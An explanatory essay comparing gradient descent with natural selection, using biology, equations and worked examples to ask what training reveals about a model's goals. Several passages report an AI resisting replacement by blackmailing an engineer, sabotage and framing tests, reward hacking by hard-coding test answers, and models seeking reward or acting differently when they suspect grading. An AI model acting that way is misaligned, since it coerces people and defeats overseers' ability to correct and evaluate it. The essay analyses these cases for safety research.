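# What selection by gradient descent tells us about how a trained system will behave

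## What the question is and the terms it needs

Developers train nearly all modern AI systems by gradient descent, which scores a system's outputs by some measure and adjusts the system a little at a time to improve the score. Natural selection also keeps what scores well, with reproduction as the measure. In both cases, an observer can know the measure and have seen the resulting behaviour, yet not know what the system or organism will do in new circumstances or what, if anything, it is trying to bring about. AI safety researchers disagree about how much we can infer about either from the measure and the observed behaviour.

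Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, ran into the problem in 2025 with its Claude 4 family. Almost all the safety training for those models used chats, in which a person typed a request and the training favoured a good reply. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that such training had been enough for models used mainly in chat. An example of the problem would be predicting, from that record alone, how the model would act as an office agent that reads a company's email and sends messages that nobody checks.

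Anthropic's testers built that setting around a fictional company. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes Anthropic's description of the emails, which implied that a new system would soon replace the model and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 drafted an email threatening to reveal the affair unless the shutdown was called off, though its chat record had given little warning of such behavior. The Decoder notes that nobody had prompted it to act maliciously. Anthropic's shorter account of the research, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that it resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the same test, so training could remove the failure.

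### How training changes a model

A language model is a neural network, which is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Cotra, in *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"*, works through a tiny network that takes in three numbers. The network multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products. It does this twice with different weights, which gives two sums, and replaces any negative sum with zero. It then repeats the process on the two results with new weights, and two numbers come out. Cotra's example has ten weights, and a large language model has billions or trillions. The layout of the calculation stays fixed during training, so whatever the model learns has to go into the weights. Cotra compares them to blanks in a template, where each way of filling in the blanks gives a different program. The model's policy is the rule, set by its particular weights,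 that determines its output in each situation.

Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the outputs on the training examples are bad. For each weight, calculus answers a small question: if this weight were slightly larger and all the others stayed put, would the loss rise or fall, and how steeply? The list of those slopes is the gradient. A gradient step moves every weight at once, each against its own slope:

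new weight = old weight − ε × slope

Here ε is the learning rate, a small number. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares the process to searching for the lowest point of a landscape in the dark by letting a ball roll a little, stopping it, and letting it roll again. If ε is small enough, each step lowers the loss by about ε times the sum of the squared slopes. The ball comes to rest in a hollow, which may not be the deepest. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, so the landscape shifts slightly between steps and the ball can escape some shallower hollows.

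Nothing in that formula refers to what the developers hoped for, or to situations outside the training examples. Hanada gives the example of a program trained to tell pictures of dogs from pictures of cats, using a collection in which several huskies happen to stand in snow. A rule that labels any picture with snow as a dog lowers the loss on those husky pictures. Snow is then a proxy, meaning something that was correlated with success during training but may not be later. Random batches help, because a batch without the snowy huskies doesn't reinforce the snow rule, but they cannot help if nearly every dog in the collection stands in snow.

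Developers of language models usually apply the gradient step in three stages, which differ in what they score. Pretraining uses an enormous body of text, mostly written by people, and scores the model on how much probability it gave to each word that came next. A model at this stage continues text, and Hanada points out that it may continue a question with more questions. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same kind of score but changes the text to prompts paired with responses that developers want the model to imitate. The first large instruction-tuning effort drew on 62 datasets and about a million such pairs.

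In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a separate grader gives each one a grade, called the reward. The grader can be a program that checks an answer, or a second model trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Hanada derives the step for the simplest version, which is close to the step for imitation. The gradient for each response is the one that would make that response more probable, multiplied by its reward. Roughly, the model imitates its own responses, and imitates the better-graded ones more strongly. A response that the model never produces in training never receives a grade. This matters for the blackmail case because a model that only chats in training has no opportunity to send an engineer a threatening email.

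A selection criterion is the quantity that determines what a process keeps. The probability of the next word, the match to a demonstration and the reward are all selection criteria.

### Natural selection in the same terms

Natural selection needs a population whose members differ in ways that affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring must tend to resemble their parents in those ways. Traits that lead to more offspring then become more common with each generation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe an example in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Ancestral squirrels with a slight urge to hide nuts survived the winter a little more often than the rest, mated in spring and passed the urge on, until hoarding became innate. The selection criterion is reproductive success. Biologists often prefer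 a wider measure, inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's effect on how many copies of its genes are passed on, through its own offspring and those of its relatives.

Gradient descent counts as selection if selection is defined broadly, as any process that makes some variants more common or more influential because of how they score on a criterion. *Optimisation*, an essay on the difference between behaviour that a process selected for an outcome and behaviour guided by predictions of the outcome, lists gradient descent as selective. One reader objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, no rejection and no competition. Another replied that each step can be seen as a choice among all the small changes open to the network, with the slope of the loss as the test. That reply is good enough for the broad definition, which leaves open how alike gradient descent and natural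 selection are in other ways. Yudkowsky and Soares stress a large difference in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*: natural selection changes a compact genome, which must then grow a brain, whereas gradient descent changes every parameter of the working system directly.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

The question "What will the system do?" can be about familiar situations, meaning those from the training distribution. This is the range of situations on which selection acted, and how often each occurred. Developers normally approach this question by keeping some examples out of training and testing the model on them, since a model could score perfectly on its training examples by memorising them. But a held-out example can be new to the model and still closely resemble the training examples. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, imagines a tool for proving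 mathematical inequalities that passes its test because the test problems reuse the forms and substitutions of the training problems. The tool breaks when mathematicians give it cases that were rare in training, such as an expression with a zero denominator.

Predicting behaviour after such a change is a different and harder problem. The change is usually called distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was selected on and those it later meets. Good behaviour sometimes carries over. The researchers who introduced instruction tuning left out one kind of task, such as translation, trained on all the others, and then tested the model on the missing kind. Hanada recounts that models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters got better at the task they had not practised, while models with 8 billion or fewer got worse. The selection criterion was the same for all of them,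 so a prediction based on the criterion alone would have been wrong about either the larger models or the smaller ones.

Neither kind of prediction establishes what the system's goal is. A goal, or motivation, is an outcome whose pursuit predicts the system's choices across situations. This definition does not specify how the system stores the goal or whether it has feelings. It is close to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which Levine defends as an increasingly useful way to describe AI agents. For example, when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

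Beavers show that answering one of these questions may not answer another. Yudkowsky and Soares mention studies in which beavers plugged holes in response to the sound of running water and ignored visible leaks that experimenters had silenced. Someone who knew only that dams help beavers survive would correctly predict that a beaver repairs an ordinary, noisy leak, but would probably be wrong about the silent one. "Keep the dam watertight" also looks like a poor description of the beaver's goal, because such a description has to predict choices in unusual cases too.

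Inferring a goal from an act can also fail because the act depended on a belief. In Levine's example, a delivery drone sets a pizza down in traffic because its map marks a highway as the destination, even though there is nothing wrong with its goal. The blackmail case is similarly ambiguous. Claude Opus 4 may have been protecting itself. Kutasov and colleagues favour another reading, that the model took the prompt for the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would be expected to do. Both readings fit the email it wrote, but they lead to different predictions about what the model would do if protecting itself required something undramatic.

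### What makes an observation evidence

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. For example, 17 heads in 20 tosses of Hanada's coin has a probability of about 0.24 if the coin lands heads 85% of the time, and about 0.001 if it is fair. The ratio is roughly 220, which is strong evidence for bias. A ratio of one favours neither hypothesis, however striking the observation. The ratio does not include how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand.

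Anyone can compute the two probabilities for a coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* notes that people can disagree about likelihoods, and that one school, the likelihoodists, would use the method only where the likelihoods are objective. Hypotheses about what a model has learned rarely give such exact probabilities, and nobody can calculate how probable a given transcript would be if the model were honest. The ratio still clarifies the dispute, because someone defending a hypothesis has to argue that the observation would have been less likely if the rival hypothesis were true.

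One hypothesis about the chat record is that the model avoids harm in every setting. A rival hypothesis is that it avoids harm in chat but falls back on patterns from pretraining elsewhere. Good behaviour in chat is about equally likely on both, so even ten thousand more good chats would leave the likelihood ratio near one. A single run of the email test does more to distinguish the two hypotheses.

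Evidence about a trained system comes from three sources, which can support different conclusions. The first is the criterion, or what the training favoured. The second is the outputs, which include everything the model has done under observation. The third is the training process, which consists of the data and their order, the network, and the size and number of the steps. Kutasov and colleagues give an example of each.

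Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of situations much like the blackmail test, keeping only those in which the assistant did not misbehave. The average rate of misconduct across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on similar transcripts in which the assistant was more likely to discuss its values and ethics reduced the rate to about 3%. Both sets fully met the criterion of not misbehaving, so someone who knew only that criterion would have had no reason to expect a fivefold difference in the results.

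The evidence from outputs is that, in a sabotage test, the model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. This result is more likely if training attached good conduct partly to a character named Claude than if it produced a general aversion to sabotage. It is only partial evidence, because the model still misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude.

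The safety data used in training contained almost no tool use, and this could have been known before anyone ran the email test. It would have justified doubt about how the model would act with tools, but it would not have been enough to predict blackmail in particular.

### The dispute

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that gradient descent amplifies whatever scores well, through whichever mechanism is easiest to reach, so the link between training and a system's eventual goals may be too complicated to predict. Critics answer that we can learn much more from training than the comparison with evolution suggests. Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that human evolution and AI training differ in the mechanisms that matter. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, proposes comparing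 gradient descent to selective breeding instead of natural selection.

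## Selection criterion, selected trait and goal

To argue from what training favoured to what a system wants, we first have to identify the trait that training selected. A selected trait is a feature that became more common, or gained more influence over behaviour, because its bearers scored well on the selection criterion. We can't tell from the criterion alone which trait met it, or from the trait alone whether the system has a goal, let alone which one.

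### Selection for and selection of

The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated part of this with his young son's toy in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), in a passage quoted in *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?* (2017). The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls of different sizes and a stack of plastic discs, with holes that get smaller towards the bottom. When the cylinder is shaken, only the smallest balls reach the lowest level. If all the smallest balls happen to be green, the toy collects green balls at the bottom, but they get there because they are small, not because they are green. In Sober's terms, there is selection for smallness and selection of greenness.

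*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) defines both terms for living things. There is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait when organisms that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, whatever the reason. If every small ball is green, a record of where the balls ended up cannot show whether size or colour made the difference. Adding a small red ball would show that size did, because it would fall to the bottom too.

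Sober was answering another philosopher, Jerry Fodor, who argued that nothing makes claims about "selection for" true. Fodor's reasons were that nature does not choose and that there is no law that large creatures are fitter than small ones, since the world contains plenty of both. Sober replied that such laws look hopeless only because they leave out the environment. He gave an example from Ronald Fisher's work on sex ratios. If a population mates at random and sons take as many resources to rear as daughters, there will be selection for producing equal numbers of each and against producing more daughters than sons.

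The example also shows why the criterion alone is a weak guide to the trait. Reproductive success was the criterion for large and small animals alike. To derive a particular trait from it, Fisher needed to know how the population mated, how much effort it took to raise sons and daughters, and which alternatives were available.

*The natures of selection* objects that any account of selection will be partly arbitrary, because there is no principled way to decide which features of a population contribute to fitness. That may be true of a whole organism, which biologists can divide into features in endless ways. It matters less when comparing two specific candidates, such as smallness and greenness, because it is clear which one would have changed the result if it had been different.

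In Hanada's example of a program that tells dogs from cats, the snow rule, unlike the colour of the balls, can affect what gets selected. If a network relies on snow, the rule causes correct answers on the pictures of snowy huskies, so training selects for it. But a rule about the shape of dogs would have caused the same correct answers, so we can't tell which rule the network learned just from knowing that training favoured correct labels on those pictures.

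The balls also show that a selected trait implies little about goals, because the balls have none. In living things, too, a selected trait may not be a goal. Sober mentions agricultural pests that underwent selection for resistance to the insecticide DDT. Resistance keeps an insect alive, but the insect does not pursue it.

### The taste for sugar

The selection criterion is easier to mistake for an organism's goal when the selected trait is itself a desire. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, Symons (1990) counts our liking for sugar as an adaptation even if it no longer helps people reproduce, because calling something an adaptation is a claim about the past.

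In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, Yudkowsky separates the cause of a taste bud from its structure and its consequences. The cause is a long history in which ancestors who liked sugar ate scarce, calorie-rich food and had children. The inherited structure is a molecular sensor connected to circuitry that makes a person want more food like what they just ate. The consequence today may be that people eat too much chocolate and have fewer children. The sensor responds to food and carries no information about reproduction. Yudkowsky says that a person deliberately trying to spread their genes would never eat a cookie unless they were starving.

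The essay takes its title from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology. They hold that organisms carry out the adaptations they inherited, and do not work out what would maximise their fitness. In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), they trace the opposite view, that organisms try to maximise fitness, to an easy confusion between natural selection and feedback mechanisms in the mind. Some of those mechanisms really do pursue goals, whereas natural selection is a feedback process that only looks a little like the pursuit of a goal. As an example of the opposite view, they quote Robin Dunbar's 1988 suggestion that the varied social behaviour within a species could come from a single rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity".

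Dunbar's rule implies that people will stop pursuing something once doing so reduces the number of offspring they have. Tooby and Cosmides expect behaviour to stay adaptive only where present conditions resemble past ones in the ways the adaptation depends on.

Symons cites the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. Tobacco and cannabis had reached them only recently, and about half the men and a third of the women smoked. An anthropologist who studied them reported that some Efe walked four and a half hours to a village, worked for two hours and walked back the same day, for a supply that lasted 12 hours. Among the men, smokers tended to be poorer, and poorer men had less success in finding wives. This is hard to reconcile with a general drive to maximise offspring, although the figures on wealth and marriage are correlations and don't prove that smoking reduced anyone's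 number of children. The writer Kaj Sotala goes further and denies that fitness is a target of selection, but the case against Dunbar's rule doesn't depend on that claim.

People still have goals on this account. Wanting sugar is one of them, since it predicts what people do in a sweet shop, but it is not the selection criterion.

### Whether a trained agent wants reward

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made a similar argument about reinforcement learning in 2022, claiming that reward is not the optimisation target. *Two notions of a goal* discusses this claim.

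A trainer might press a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Just before each press, the robot's network has been running the computations for recognising rubbish, steering towards it and gripping it. The press triggers an update that makes those computations more likely in similar situations. In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, the reward only scales that update, and the network need never receive the reward as an input.

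Turner saw no reason to expect the robot to press the button itself, even if it learned that it could. The robot has never acted in order to get the button pressed, so training has not strengthened any tendency to do so. If its goal is to get rubbish into bins, it also has a reason to leave the button alone, because an update that made it care about the button would lead to less rubbish in bins.

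Turner argued that training selects for whatever always accompanied reward just as strongly as it selects for reward. This was a reply to the objection that training selects for high reward and so should produce agents that want reward. If the robot received a reward exactly when rubbish went into the bin, a robot that wanted rubbish in the bin would have scored as well as one that wanted reward. The two motives are like size and colour in the toy when every small ball is green.

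Turner's argument was about methods that directly raise or lower the probability of actions, and it assumed an agent that knows nothing about reward early in training. Language models don't fit that assumption, because by the time reinforcement learning begins they have read a great deal about graders, tests and AI systems that chase reward. If a model sometimes reasons about what the grader will accept, and this earns higher marks, the update strengthens that reasoning, as Turner described. Such reasoning may also be useful across many more tasks than any particular skill, since working out what the grader will accept helps with writing sonnets as well as solving mazes. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, adds that reward is a simple goal which requires no unnecessary intermediate reasoning. Turner has since accepted that pretraining makes reward-seeking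 more likely than he thought in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously from reinforcement learning.

Both views are compatible with cheating. A coding model that writes the expected test answers into its program instead of solving the problem may want reward, or it may have learned a trick that training strengthened. A better test would let an agent choose between reward without a finished task and a finished task without reward. Turner's view predicts that the agent will finish the task, whereas a reward-seeker would take the reward.

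The views also differ about what happens after training. *Two notions of a goal* points out that once training stops, the agent acts on its aims but training no longer shapes them. If someone then removed the button, a robot that wanted rubbish in bins would carry on, while one that wanted reward might stop, or might carry on because it suspected that someone was still grading it. To predict what the reward-seeking robot would do, a forecaster would need to know what it believed. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* judges that the misalignment of current models increasingly resembles fitness-seeking, a family of motives, including reward-seeking, that centre on doing well in training and evaluations.

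### Selected behaviour and prediction

How a system succeeds in familiar circumstances is also a clue to how it will behave in new ones. *Optimisation* distinguishes selected behaviour from behaviour guided by predictions. It claims that a system guided by predictions keeps achieving its goal in new circumstances as long as its model of the world covers them, whereas selected behaviour usually carries over poorly.

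Selection can spread a trait among bacteria without any of them predicting that it will help. Futuyma (2004) describes laboratory work on *E. coli* with mutations in the gene for an enzyme that provides energy from lactose. The bacteria divided faster when a mutation made the enzyme more active and more slowly when it made the enzyme less active. A more active version would therefore spread in a lactose-rich environment. Bacteria then moved to a dish without lactose would still have the mutation, whether or not it was still useful.

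An Atari agent is harder to classify. Everitt (2018) reports that an algorithm called DQN outperformed humans on a majority of Atari games. It receives the pixels on the screen, chooses a joystick action and gets a reward based on the score. *Optimisation* lists gradient descent on Atari games as selective, but DQN also makes predictions. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains that it learns an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of this error:

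R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action there, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose every estimate starts at zero, γ is 0.9, and some action earns 10 points. The error is 10, and if each adjustment covers half the error, the estimate for that action rises to 5. The next time the agent takes the step leading up to that action, the error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the estimate for the earlier step rises to 2.25, even though that step earned no points. With repetition, the estimates gradually rise for all the actions that led to the reward.

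DQN therefore predicts how much reward will follow an action, but not what will appear on the screen. If a programmer swapped the effects of two buttons, its estimates would be wrong until further training corrected them. Butlin notes that DQN trains on each game separately and loses its ability to play one when it learns another. Once training is over and its weights are fixed, DQN would make the same moves even if a programmer disconnected the reward signal, because its only input is the screen.

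A traditional chess program predicts more fully. Its programmers supply the rules, and it plays out possible moves and replies, scores the resulting positions and picks the most promising move. It can find a good move even in a position that no game has reached. Everitt also mentions AlphaZero, a single algorithm with superhuman performance in chess, Go and shogi, which *Optimisation* classes as a mixture. Training produces a network that proposes moves and evaluates positions. AlphaZero uses this network to guide its search, and the search results become new training data. It should cope with an unfamiliar position if the search can look far enough ahead, but it may do badly where it has to rely on the network's evaluation of a kind of position that was rare in training.

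"It is trying to win" is a good description of a chess program because it predicts the program's moves in positions nobody has tested. In a traditional chess program, a programmer, not selection, supplied that goal. A system can therefore have a goal that selection did not produce. Selection can also act on systems that have no goals.

Selection can also produce predictors. One reader of *Optimisation* suggested that this happens when the training environment is so complicated and varied that the easiest solution is an agent that adapts to local conditions itself. Such an agent might remain capable in new circumstances, but the goal it had acquired would determine what it used its abilities for.

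### What a trait is for

Philosophers of biology can also say that the function of the taste for sugar is to obtain calories. According to the selected-effects account, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander helped develop, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it. Bourrat (2021) notes that many regard this as one of the most attractive accounts of function. The account relies on something like Sober's distinction. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so only the pumping is its function. A heart that has stopped pumping still has that function, which is why we can say it is malfunctioning.

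Butlin extends the account to machine learning, arguing that combinations of weights can have functions because training preserves them for their effects. The extension needs limits, because things can persist through their effects without having a function. For example, gas escaping from a leaky hose may poison whoever comes to mend it, so the leak persists, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in counting learning from feedback as a source of functions because, like natural selection, it can build complex systems that reliably bring about outcomes.

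A system whose parts have functions may still have no goal. Butlin compares DQN with AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. AlexNet's weights have the function of producing correct labels. But its answer to one image doesn't affect which image comes next, so it cannot learn to give an answer for its later effects. DQN's actions do affect what it sees next, and its training strengthens actions that earn nothing at the time but lead to points later. Butlin concludes that DQN has a goal and AlexNet does not. He also concludes that a language model that has only been through pretraining has no goal, because its predictions during pretraining don't affect the text it receives next.

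This notion of a goal depends on a system's history, so it doesn't always help predict what the system will do. Butlin considers a network that learns by imitation to copy a reinforcement learning agent. He denies that the copy is an agent, because its training was not sensitive to the consequences of its actions. But an exact copy will behave the same way as the original.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look at the policy instead of its history. One version of their measure is the probability of getting the policy by picking a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it, divided by the probability of getting it by picking a policy at random. This likelihood ratio would be the same for an exact copy as for the original. In tests on small artificial environments with ten states, the most informative sign was whether a policy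 stayed put, which goal-directed policies did less often. A measure like this is more useful for forecasting than Butlin's test, but a high score only suggests that the policy pursues something, without identifying what.

Knowing a trait's function doesn't by itself predict much in a new setting either. Even if the function of sweet taste is to obtain calories, many people happily consume sweeteners that contain none, because the tongue responds to sweetness, not to calories.

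A trait's function is more informative when we also know the conditions the trait relied on. Symons argues that any description of an adaptation must include, at least implicitly, the features of the past environment to which it was adapted, and that selection can only build mechanisms that respond to detectable signs. For sweet taste, the sign was sweetness, which reliably accompanied calories. We can then predict that the taste will still lead people to calories where sweet food is nourishing, and that people will still seek sweetness where it no longer accompanies calories. But we can't make these predictions from the function alone, because we also need to know the sign. Someone who knew only that a network's weights had the function of recognising dogs could not say what it would do with a photograph of a husky on a beach, because the network might rely partly on the background.

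## How natural selection and gradient descent compare mathematically

We can compare biologists' equations for how selection changes a population with the formula for a gradient step. Under some assumptions, random mutation followed by selection amounts to gradient descent with added noise. But these assumptions leave out a lot of biology, and even in a toy case with three policies, the two processes can push the same policy in opposite directions.

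### The Price equation and Lande's equation

George Price's equation splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives a version that we can write like this:

change in mean z = Cov(W, z) + E(W Δz)

Here z is a parent's value for the trait, such as its height. W is the parent's relative fitness, which is its number of offspring divided by the population average. Δz is how much its offspring differ from it in that trait. The covariance, Cov, is positive if parents with a high z tend to have a high W. E is an average over all parents.

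In a hypothetical population of self-fertilising plants, half are 10 cm tall and half are 20 cm. Each short plant leaves one seedling and each tall plant leaves three, so W is 0.5 for the short plants and 1.5 for the tall ones. The average height is 15 cm, and the covariance is 2.5. If the seedlings grow as tall as their parents, the next generation averages 17.5 cm. If poor soil makes each seedling 1 cm shorter than its parent, the second term is −1 and the average rises by only 1.5 cm.

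The equation only rearranges the definition of an average, so it holds for any population but predicts nothing until someone supplies the fitnesses.

Russell Lande's equation handles several traits at once:

change in mean traits = G × β

The selection gradient, β, is a list of slopes, each measuring how much relative fitness rises with one trait when the others stay the same. The genetic covariance matrix, G, shows how much heritable variation each trait has and which traits offspring tend to inherit together. Frank's version instead uses the covariances of the traits themselves, which gives the same answer only if offspring fully inherit their parents' differences.

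Suppose height has a heritable variance of 4, and plants that inherit extra height also tend to inherit shallower roots, with a covariance of −2. If the slope is 0.1 for height and zero for root depth, height rises by 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 and root depth falls by 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. Sober would call this selection for height and selection of shallow roots.

So selection climbs a gradient, though usually not by the steepest route, and it cannot move the population in a direction with no heritable variation. Frank shows that the rise in mean relative fitness due to selection equals the variance in fitness, which is 0.25 in the plant example. If every plant left the same number of seedlings, the variance would be zero and selection would change nothing. The result treats fitnesses as fixed, but they often change. Once most plants are tall, they may shade one another, and height may no longer help a plant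 leave more seedlings.

Gradient descent has the same form, with the learning rate in place of G. The learning rate is the same for every weight and doesn't link changes in one weight to changes in another. But behaviours can still change together, because they can depend on the same weights. Suppose the same weights make a model both more polite and more long-winded. If raters reward politeness and ignore length, a step that makes the model more polite will also make it wordier. For small steps, the change in behaviours is again a matrix multiplied by a list of slopes, and this matrix measures how much each pair of behaviours depends on the same weights. To predict the side effects of training, we would need to know this matrix as well as what the raters reward.

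### When mutation and selection amount to gradient descent

Frank argues that natural selection and most learning algorithms share one form:

change in θ = Mf + b + ξ

The parameters θ can be an organism's traits or a network's weights. The force f is usually the slope of performance, and the metric M stretches or turns the step that f would produce. M is a covariance matrix in natural selection, and in Newton's method it is calculated from the curvature of the performance landscape. The bias b covers changes that don't come from the current slope, such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is noise.

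Frank presents this law as a way of dividing up change, not as an empirical hypothesis. It helps locate differences between algorithms, but two processes that both satisfy it can still produce different results because their M, b and ξ may differ.

In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) prove a more specific result about a single network trained by a simple procedure. Each step adds a small random number to every weight and measures the loss again. If the loss has not gone up, the change is kept. If it has gone up by ΔU, the change is kept with probability e^(−kΔU), where k sets how strict the test is.

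We can check the theorem by hand for one weight with a slope of 2, k = 1 and mutations of plus or minus 0.1. A downhill mutation always survives, while an uphill one raises the loss by 0.2 and survives about 82% of the time. The average move is therefore half of −0.1 plus half of 0.082, or about −0.009. For small mutations, the theorem gives an average move of −(k × variance of the mutations ÷ 2) × slope, which is −0.01. So the procedure goes downhill on average without anyone calculating a slope. If k is infinite, no harmful mutation survives, and the average move is still downhill but no longer shrinks as the slope gets gentler.

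The theorem applies to the average over many runs. In the example, each accepted mutation moves the weight by 0.1, about eleven times the average drift, so a single run deviates considerably from the average and two runs may settle in different local minima. Whitelam and colleagues also exclude more elaborate schemes, such as those with interacting populations or mutations that change the network's layout.

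Some models with populations do reduce to noisy gradient steps in the same limit. In one, each mutation either spreads to the whole population or dies out before the next one appears. Another allows many mutations at once, as long as individuals can pass them to one another and not only to their offspring. These models still leave out separate species, learning within a lifetime, and traits whose value depends on what the rest of the population is doing.

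Calling these models "stochastic gradient descent" also arguably stretches the term. In ordinary training, the noise comes from the choice of examples in each batch. Here it comes from the mutations, and the step size can depend on the slope in a different way. The models do belong to a broad family of noisy gradient methods, which supports the conclusion that blind mutation can find the direction of the gradient. But it doesn't show that evolution and training share an inductive bias, meaning a tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that score equally well.

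### Two policies that score equally well

Consider a model that handles each task by picking one of three fixed policies, A, B or C, at random. Policy i has a share w_i of the attempts and earns an average reward r_i, and the average over all attempts is r̄. If the policies were types of organism and reward were fitness, their shares would follow the replicator equation, a standard formula from evolutionary game theory:

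dw_i/dt = w_i(r_i − r̄)

The left side is the rate at which a type's share changes. A type with above-average fitness gains share, and the shares of two equally fit types change by the same percentage.

Language models usually produce probabilities through a softmax. Each option has a score called a logit, η_i, and its share is e^(η_i) divided by the sum of the same expression for all the options. Gradient ascent, which is gradient descent with the sign reversed so as to raise the reward, changes the logits. Raising η_i a little increases w_i at the rate w_i(1 − w_i) and reduces every other share w_j at the rate w_i w_j. Adding up the effects on the average reward gives the slope, so gradient ascent moves each logit at this rate:

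dη_i/dt = w_i(r_i − r̄)

The right side is the same as before, but it now gives the change in the logit. To find the change in the share, we subtract the share-weighted average of the logit changes and multiply the result by w_i.

Suppose A, B and C have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and A and B each earn a reward of 1 while C earns nothing. Then r̄ is 0.9, and the weighted average change in the logits is 0.036.

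| Policy | Share | Reward | Replicator: change in share | Gradient ascent: change in logit | Gradient ascent: change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.0144 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | +0.03 | +0.03 | −0.0018 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.0126 |

Under the replicator equation, both good policies gain, and A stays twice as common as B. Under gradient ascent, B becomes less common relative to A, even though it scores as well. The model tries A more often, so A gets more reinforcement and its logit rises faster than B's.

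Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove the general result as Proposition 2.1 and train language models built to resemble such a mixture. The proposition assumes that the policies never change, that their rewards are not all equal, and that training follows the exact gradient in tiny steps. Under these conditions, the share of every policy with less than the highest reward shrinks to zero. If two policies tie for the highest reward and one is more common, the ratio of its share to the other's keeps growing.

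They leave open whether B would keep some share in the end, but in this model it doesn't. The sum of the logits stays constant and C's logit falls without limit, so A's or B's must rise without limit. Barzdukas and colleagues show that e^(−η_B) − e^(−η_A) stays constant when A and B score equally. Here that difference is positive, so B's logit cannot rise without limit. A's logit therefore must, and A's share approaches 1. After a long time t, B's share falls only in proportion to 1/√t and C's in proportion to 1/t, so a run that stops early may leave both good policies in use.

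In Frank's terms, replicator dynamics and gradient ascent on the logits differ only in the metric. Replicator dynamics multiply the list of rewards by the covariance matrix of the shares once, while gradient ascent multiplies it by that matrix twice. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that natural gradient ascent, a variant that corrects for the shape of the softmax, gives the replicator equation exactly.

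A real network is more complicated because its policies share weights and change during training. But the result shows that the starting point can determine which of two equally rewarded policies training selects.

### Credit, information and inheritance

Natural selection acts on all of an organism's genes together, through the number of offspring the organism leaves. A harmful mutation can therefore spread for a while if it sits next to a helpful one. Recombination, the shuffling of genes in sexual reproduction, gradually separates them, and it also brings together helpful mutations that arose in different individuals. Gradient descent needs this less because it computes a separate slope for each weight. Even when a whole response gets a single grade, the gradient measures how each weight affected the probability of that response.

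Evolution strategies, a family of training methods that score randomly altered copies of a network, make it possible to put a number on what the missing slopes cost. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, calculate how much of each step lies along the gradient when the slope is constant. As a fraction of the step's squared length, it is

(1 + (N + 1)s) ÷ (d + (N + 1)s)

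where N is the number of altered copies, d is the number of weights, and s, between 0 and 1, is the part of the variation in reward that the slope explains. With 30 copies and 4 billion weights, the fraction is at most about eight billionths. The rest of the step is random movement.

A single score for the whole system can also be an advantage. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses evolution strategies because its reward depends on comparing a model's direct answer with a separate answer about its own knowledge. A reward that spans two outputs is hard to use in ordinary training on individual examples, but an evolution strategy needs only a total score for each copy of the model.

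Yudkowsky and Soares stress that natural selection changes a genome, while gradient descent changes the working system itself. This also affects what passes from one step to the next. A child who learns that a certain berry makes her ill does not pass on that knowledge in her genes. Her children inherit a capacity for disgust and a brain that can learn, but they have to find out about the berry for themselves or be told. In Price's equation, her lesson can affect W by keeping her alive, but genetic inheritance does not carry it into her offspring's starting traits. Selection on animals that learn therefore acts on something more like the settings of a training run than a finished policy. Each step of gradient descent instead starts from the weights the last one left, a difference that matters for arguments from human evolution to AI.

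### Fine-tuning language models by evolution

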